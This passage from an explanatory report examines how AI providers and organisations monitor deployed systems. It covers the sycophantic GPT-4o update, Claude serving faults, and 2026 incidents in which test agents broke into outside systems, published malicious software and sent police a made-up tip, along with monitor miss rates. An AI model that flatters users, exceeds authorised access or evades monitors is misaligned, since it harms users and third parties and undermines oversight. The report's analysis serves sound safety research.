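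A language model's answer can still be wrong, but there is often no single right answer to compare it with. For example, there is no reference answer for how much praise a business plan deserves. Providers therefore mostly look for particular kinds of bad behaviour, whether or not the input was unusual.

### What providers watch instead

The fastest checks are classifiers that read a user's request or the model's answer and block certain content. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's released models have real-time classifiers to stop prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware. Another classifier, in the "auto mode" of its programming agent Claude Code, checks actions before the agent carries them out. If it denies one, the agent can try something else, but after three denials in a row the user has to decide. These classifiers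 act as on-board monitors and, like other such monitors, can reduce availability. Anthropic does not use either kind in its cybersecurity tests because they would flag too much of the intended work.

User feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, bug reports and public complaints, can reveal problems that nobody wrote a classifier for. Like the triggers in a car fleet, it gives a biased sample, because a user who is happy with a wrong answer has no reason to report it.

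Providers can also look for patterns in many conversations at once. Anthropic built a system called Clio to do this without having staff read the conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, sets out the main steps:

1. A language model extracts the main points of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. The system groups similar conversations into clusters.
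3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model checks each remaining cluster's summary for personal information and scores it from 1 (names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details).

The third step protects privacy but makes rare hazards harder to find. Suppose an analyst runs Clio on a million conversations, and in 40 of them the model gives the same dangerous advice about a medicine. Those 40 are too few to form their own cluster, so they are either dropped or added to a larger cluster about medicines, whose summary may not mention the advice. Clio is better suited to detecting that many people have begun to ask about medicines.

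Reviews of complete logs can find rarer events. Software searches the logs for suspicious signs, a language model reads the transcripts the software selects, and people examine the most serious cases. Anthropic also has a team that investigates deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Like vehicle recalls, these cases show that monitoring catches some problems, but they don't show what share it catches.

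### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tended to please users. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI traced the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. In the relevant stage of training, the model writes answers, several measures score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

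The update did well in OpenAI's standard behaviour tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company already had a written rule against sycophancy.

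The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the training had rewarded. Suppose an update raises the share of positive ratings from 90% to 92% but also encourages a harmful decision in 1 conversation in 1,000. The average rating would still improve, and the people encouraged to make harmful decisions may have given a thumbs-up themselves.

After the release, OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread public reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and would even support delusions. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began. It changed the model's system prompt that night as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

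OpenAI withdrew the update five days after first releasing it, which was fast compared with the robotaxi updates, and it had a working earlier version to return to. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a short-lived fault could reach many people. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow behavioural problems to block a release, even when the A/B results look good.

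### The faults in Claude's answers

In August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
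| Some answers contained out-of-place text, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September |
| A fault in the software for Google's chips could discard the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault, which sent requests to the wrong servers, initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed work among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Some users had a much larger share of their requests misrouted, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted.

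Anthropic's checks before release included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. None revealed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result may show no drop. Complaints led to the discovery. They began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's change.

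The early complaints were hard to interpret because misrouting a small share of requests barely changes the overall complaint rate. If, for example, 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones lead to a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only from 1% to about 1.07%. Misrouting 16% raises it to 2.4%, which is hard to overlook. The GPT-4o update changed the default model's behaviour for everyone, and its fault was clear within three days. The first Claude fault at first affected fewer than 1 request in 100 and lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix.

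No check for unfamiliar inputs would have caught the fault, because the users' requests were ordinary and the servers processed them incorrectly. Anthropic decided to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the live service. Even then, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would affect only about 4 of 500 test questions, and the average score would fall by less than one percentage point even if all four answers went from right to wrong. Comparing scores between groups of servers would make such a fault easier to detect.

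### How the 2026 test incidents came to light

In 2026, several organisations found that AI agents had entered or tried to enter real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The agents were doing hacking exercises with some safeguards turned off, so the incidents do not show how often agents do this in ordinary use. They show that a serious event can go unnoticed for a long time even when a complete log exists.

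| Who ran the test | Earliest known event | Discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Late May | 19–20 July | A security alert |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April | 24 July | A log review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | Collecting logs for outside investigators |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25 July | 28 July | General network monitoring |

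OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one team noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this early warning was, and the tests resumed. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, which publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and the company connected the two events the next day.

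Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found three incidents within a day among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything. The review had missed one set of logs, which Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Those logs contained a fourth incident, from January.

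Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Together they involved seven test runs, or about one in a million of the selected transcripts. Reviewing the selected transcripts at one minute each would have taken a person more than 75 working years, so the second stage also had to be automatic.

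Before these incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If a company reviews a random 1% of its runs, the chance of including at least one of seven bad runs is about 7%, and reviewing 10% raises it to only about 52%. Anthropic has since extended its log monitoring to most of its internal use of agents and added a classifier that can stop a test in progress.

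Reviewing every run does not guarantee detection either. Anthropic tested one of its existing log monitors on the first three incidents and concluded that it would have flagged two of them. In the other incident, an agent published malicious software on a public site, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions.

AISI, a British government body, detected its incident much sooner. According to its *Incident Report*, network monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed the logs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. The alert was useful even though nobody had designed it to watch AI agents. However, AISI notes that a monitor built for the test could have intervened earlier.

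An initial scan by METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties in its own tests, but Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases, such as models submitting forms on real websites. In one case, a model used a form to send the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a murder. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model submitted the tip on 18 July and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police system had marked the tip as spam, but the department still called the delay "unacceptable".

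Judging why an agent acted also took longer than establishing what it did. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the agents had written that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the agents had disregarded considerable evidence that they were not, and had acted recklessly. Investigators may therefore be able to count incidents weeks before they can assess how serious they are.

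### Rates of flagged behaviour in ordinary use

Published rates from everyday use are scarce. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, lists some results from the company's 2026 log monitoring. The monitor flagged attempts to get around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model outputs) and clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002%.

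An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task, so these figures do not directly give the risk per task. If 0.01% of completions contained an attempt to get around a restriction, and the attempts were independent of each other, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one. In practice, attempts probably cluster in difficult tasks, so fewer tasks would be affected but some would contain several attempts.

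The rates also include only what the monitor flagged. If it detects half of all dishonest answers, the true rate is twice the recorded one, before any correction for false alarms. Having people check a random sample of unflagged completions would be the quickest way to improve the estimate, but if 2 in a million of these are dishonest, the reviewers would have to read about 1.5 million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

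Tests cannot easily fill this gap. In Anthropic's simulations of the 2026 incidents, its newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but the company does not know how often the conditions that provoke such actions occur in real use. It calls designing tests that represent real use an open research problem.

### Privacy and inspection

Car recordings mostly show public roads, while conversations with a language model may contain medical worries, trade secrets or a client's legal documents. Many companies therefore want "zero data retention", under which the provider analyses requests and answers and then discards them. Anthropic had required business customers to let it retain data from its most capable models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the company dropped this requirement after customers objected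 that retention made sensitive work difficult.

Developers should keep logs because some problems become visible only later. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after a month, it could not have found the January incident in August. Logs are also less useful if engineers cannot read them. During the Claude quality faults, internal privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic says that this protected users but kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults.

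Summaries such as Clio's are one compromise, but they do not remove the privacy risk. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages of processing, especially if the stages fail together. A summary could also reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying any member. *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from the summaries.

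Another compromise is to leave the logs with the customer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which cloud storage controlled by the customer holds the data needed to detect misuse. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, automated checks still run, but their alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them. A month before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had announced its own method of safety monitoring without retained data.

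This gives businesses a good answer to the privacy objection, but each now has to staff its own alert queue. It may also make a weak pattern harder to find. If a new fault causes three odd alerts at each of 20 companies, every company may dismiss its three as noise, whereas an analyst who saw all 60 would probably investigate.

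## Surveys of how organisations monitor

An alert queue is useful only if somebody reads it, knows what is normal and has the authority to switch the system off. Most of the evidence on whether organisations meet these conditions comes from workshops, questionnaires, interviews and literature reviews. This evidence can show what people say they do and what they find hard, but not whether monitoring prevents harm, because that requires comparing harm with and without a monitor.

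### The NIST workshops

In April and May 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST, held three online workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.

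CAISI did not record the sessions, so the participants' comments come from staff notes, the chat log and shared documents. The literature review began with 23 papers and grew through their reference lists, further searches and participants' suggestions. Each paper had to describe a real case of monitoring or improve the methods for measuring systems in use. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

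| Category | What it checks | Examples of obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Missing ground truth, no agreed baselines |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Logs scattered over many servers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of who the users are or what they intend |
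| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Models that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Rules that differ between places and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | No agreed measures of benefit |

A fault can fall into more than one of these categories. When Anthropic's servers misrouted requests to Claude in 2025, the cause was operational, but users noticed worse answers, which is a functionality problem. If separate teams monitor the two categories, one may see a routine server change and the other an unexplained rise in complaints.

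Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. This is plausible, but the counts measure only how often people raised a subject, and inviting different participants could have changed them.

The report also divides the difficulties into three types. A gap is an area that has had too little attention, such as how to set the thresholds that should trigger a review. A barrier is a known obstacle, such as correct answers that arrive late or never. An open question is an unsettled one, such as how often to re-evaluate a system. The types are meant to point to different kinds of research, since a gap may need new work and a barrier may need a way around a familiar problem. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the types overlap. Their report lists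 the detection of deceptive behaviour as a barrier, whereas NIST's *New Report*, which announces the same document, lists methods for detecting it as a gap.

Several difficulties applied to all six categories. Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to measure. Measures that suit one use may not suit another, which makes shared tools hard to build. Companies that supply a model often cannot see how their customers use it, and the customers have no way to inspect the model's internal workings.

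Other difficulties concerned what happens after an alarm. One participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" OpenAI's 2026 test incidents show why this matters, because the tests resumed despite an early warning.

Participants also said that customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring, that people who can interpret the results are hard to hire, and that companies have little reason to publish their incidents. One participant said that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, as the public record on robotaxis also suggests.

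### What the literature covers

Naveed and colleagues' September 2025 review is broader, covering both academic papers and practitioner sources such as company blogs and tool documentation. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the top 200 Google results, which produced 9,147 items, or 8,365 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 322 by screening titles and abstracts, added 109 by following citations, and kept 136 after reading the texts. Of these, 100 were formal academic publications and 36 were other sources, including preprints.

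The review excluded work on large language models, as well as papers that present only a method for detecting drift or out-of-distribution inputs. Most papers on the detectors and two-sample tests described earlier would therefore not qualify. The review shows how people write about monitoring as a whole process, but it is little help in judging how much research exists on any one detector.

Across the 136 sources, the aspects most often monitored were a model's performance, drift in its input data, and anomalies. Data drift made up 26% of the monitored aspects in the practitioner sources and 18% in the academic ones. Fairness was also fairly common. Privacy, trust and environmental impact appeared only in the academic sources, and just one source covered business value or how much people used the system.

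Academics and practitioners also gave different reasons for monitoring. Declining model performance came up about twice as often in practitioner sources (28% against 13%), and safety violations about twice as often in academic ones (17% against 8%). Naveed and colleagues link the academic interest in safety to the many papers on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software, such as cars and robots). The lower practitioner figure for safety does not show that carmakers neglect safety monitoring, because they may have good reasons not to describe it on a public website, and most practitioner sources in the review named no industry.

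Grafana and Prometheus were among the tools mentioned most often in the sources. Both are general-purpose programs that track things like response times and processor load, so a company can run them well and still not know that its model's answers have become less accurate.

The review's most useful finding is that monitors get little testing in real use. About 53% of the sources tested ideas in a laboratory, simulation or similar setting, and 24% proposed a solution with no real evaluation. Only 13% were evaluations in industry, and that group includes surveys and interviews, which do not test a monitor. About 70% of practitioner sources mentioned no limitations, compared with 32% of academic ones.

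*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a newer review by much the same team, had similar findings and this time included generative AI. It examined 94 sources, of which 78 presented an approach or a tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had an offline or controlled one, and nine had one in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from practitioner sources and vendors' claims. In the systems the sources described, data collection and alarms were largely automated, but people still did much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and responding to them.

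Even a live test may show only that a monitor raises useful alarms. To test whether it prevents harm, a company could respond to alarms at some sites and record them silently at others, then compare the number of injuries or wrong decisions. Hospitals have run sepsis models silently to measure their accuracy, but measuring whether a monitor reduces harm requires both groups, and they would have to be very large if the accidents are rare.

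### What practitioners report

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 machine learning practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. They recruited 63 mainly through direct messages and adverts on social media, and the other 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

Most respondents preferred automated monitoring, but many still relied on manual checks because the automated tools were too complex or did not suit their work. They found it hard to connect the tools to their systems and to choose alert thresholds. They also complained of extra work, the cost of storing logs, and alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alerts that they stop paying attention. Alert fatigue is unsurprising because false alarms can outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Respondents asked for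 monitors that could be generated automatically and for advice on fixing the problems found.

About 70% of respondents said they had encountered problems with a system in use. The other 30% may have had no problems, or may have had no way to detect them. Good monitoring can make a system look worse by revealing problems that would otherwise be missed, so the number of problems teams report cannot show whether monitoring reduces them.

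Naveed and colleagues summarise research based on 10 interviews about specifying training data and runtime monitors for safety-critical systems. The interviewees were unsure which checks to run, could not easily explain the model's decisions, worried about the monitor's computing load, and found too little technical guidance in safety standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published later, still leaves much of this to each project.

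Shankar and colleagues, whose work the same paper describes, interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers about running models in use. The engineers described manual work, shared across a team, that included investigating alerts, tracing faults through long chains of models and data, and debugging rare errors. Rare errors are hard to debug because an engineer who sees one once may be unable to reproduce it. Interviews like these are a good way to learn how monitoring fails, but 10 or 18 people are too few to show how often it fails.

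A separate survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, also summarised there, found that most models in use were not monitored at all. The rest of this evidence may overstate how common monitoring is, because people whose organisations do no monitoring have less reason to attend a workshop on it or write about their methods.

The samples also include few people who work on systems where a missed error can kill someone. In the survey of 91, education was the most common field (27%), and 12% had worked in healthcare. Only 6% mentioned deploying models on devices such as phones, rather than on servers or in the cloud. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and just over half had at most three years' experience with machine learning. More than a third lived in Pakistan. A small software team's difficulties may differ greatly from those of a robotaxi operator with a safety board.

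At the largest CAISI workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants identified as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors of AI, though they could choose more than one role. The job titles in the survey are mostly engineers, developers and managers. Neither breakdown lists nurses who receive sepsis alerts, remote assistants for self-driving cars, drivers who must take over from automated systems, or people harmed by unnoticed errors as groups.

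*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that earlier studies documented what practitioners find difficult, but none systematically described what information practitioners record. Without such a description, an outsider cannot tell whether a team that complains about drift lacks a good test or lacks the data to run one.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for providers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for instance in biometric identification or the courts, or because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale according to a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities, within 2 to 15 days depending on type and severity, according to the law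 firm Jones Walker.

An amendment in July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed the timetable.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Official guidance on monitoring plans | By 2 September 2027 |
| Main requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 December 2027 |
| Main requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
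| Compliance of older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

The first date comes from the amended *Article 113*, which applies the Act from 2 August 2026 except where it lists another date. The article postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems but not Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a regulatory database, therefore treats the duties in both articles as already in force for AI in regulated products.

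On a literal reading, the duties in Articles 72 and 73 may apply to few providers before December 2027. The rules that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, and the amended Article 111 exempts systems first sold before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities. Some products could stay exempt for much longer, because new units of an exempt model remain exempt while its design stays the same. How many do will depend largely on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

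The Act's monitoring duties do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety rules, including the reporting rules for automated vehicles described earlier. The amendment treats machinery similarly, but the European Commission must add requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028 that reflect Articles 72 and 73.

The duties address some of the difficulties practitioners describe. A legal obligation gives companies a reason to pay for monitoring and to report incidents they might prefer to keep private. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks as one of Article 73's aims. A common template should also make reports easier to compare.

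The duties do less to address the lack of standards. The European Union postponed the main requirements partly because standards were late, a gap that participants also raised at the CAISI workshops. The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that providers can adapt monitoring to their own organisation. That flexibility suits a field where useful measures differ between products, but it makes it harder for an authority to judge whether a particular plan is good enough.

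Like adverse-event reports on medical AI, incident reports under Article 73 will miss harm that shows only as a pattern across many cases. Only the monitoring under Article 72 could reveal such a pattern, if the monitoring plan includes comparing the system's outputs with correct answers, such as confirmed diagnoses.
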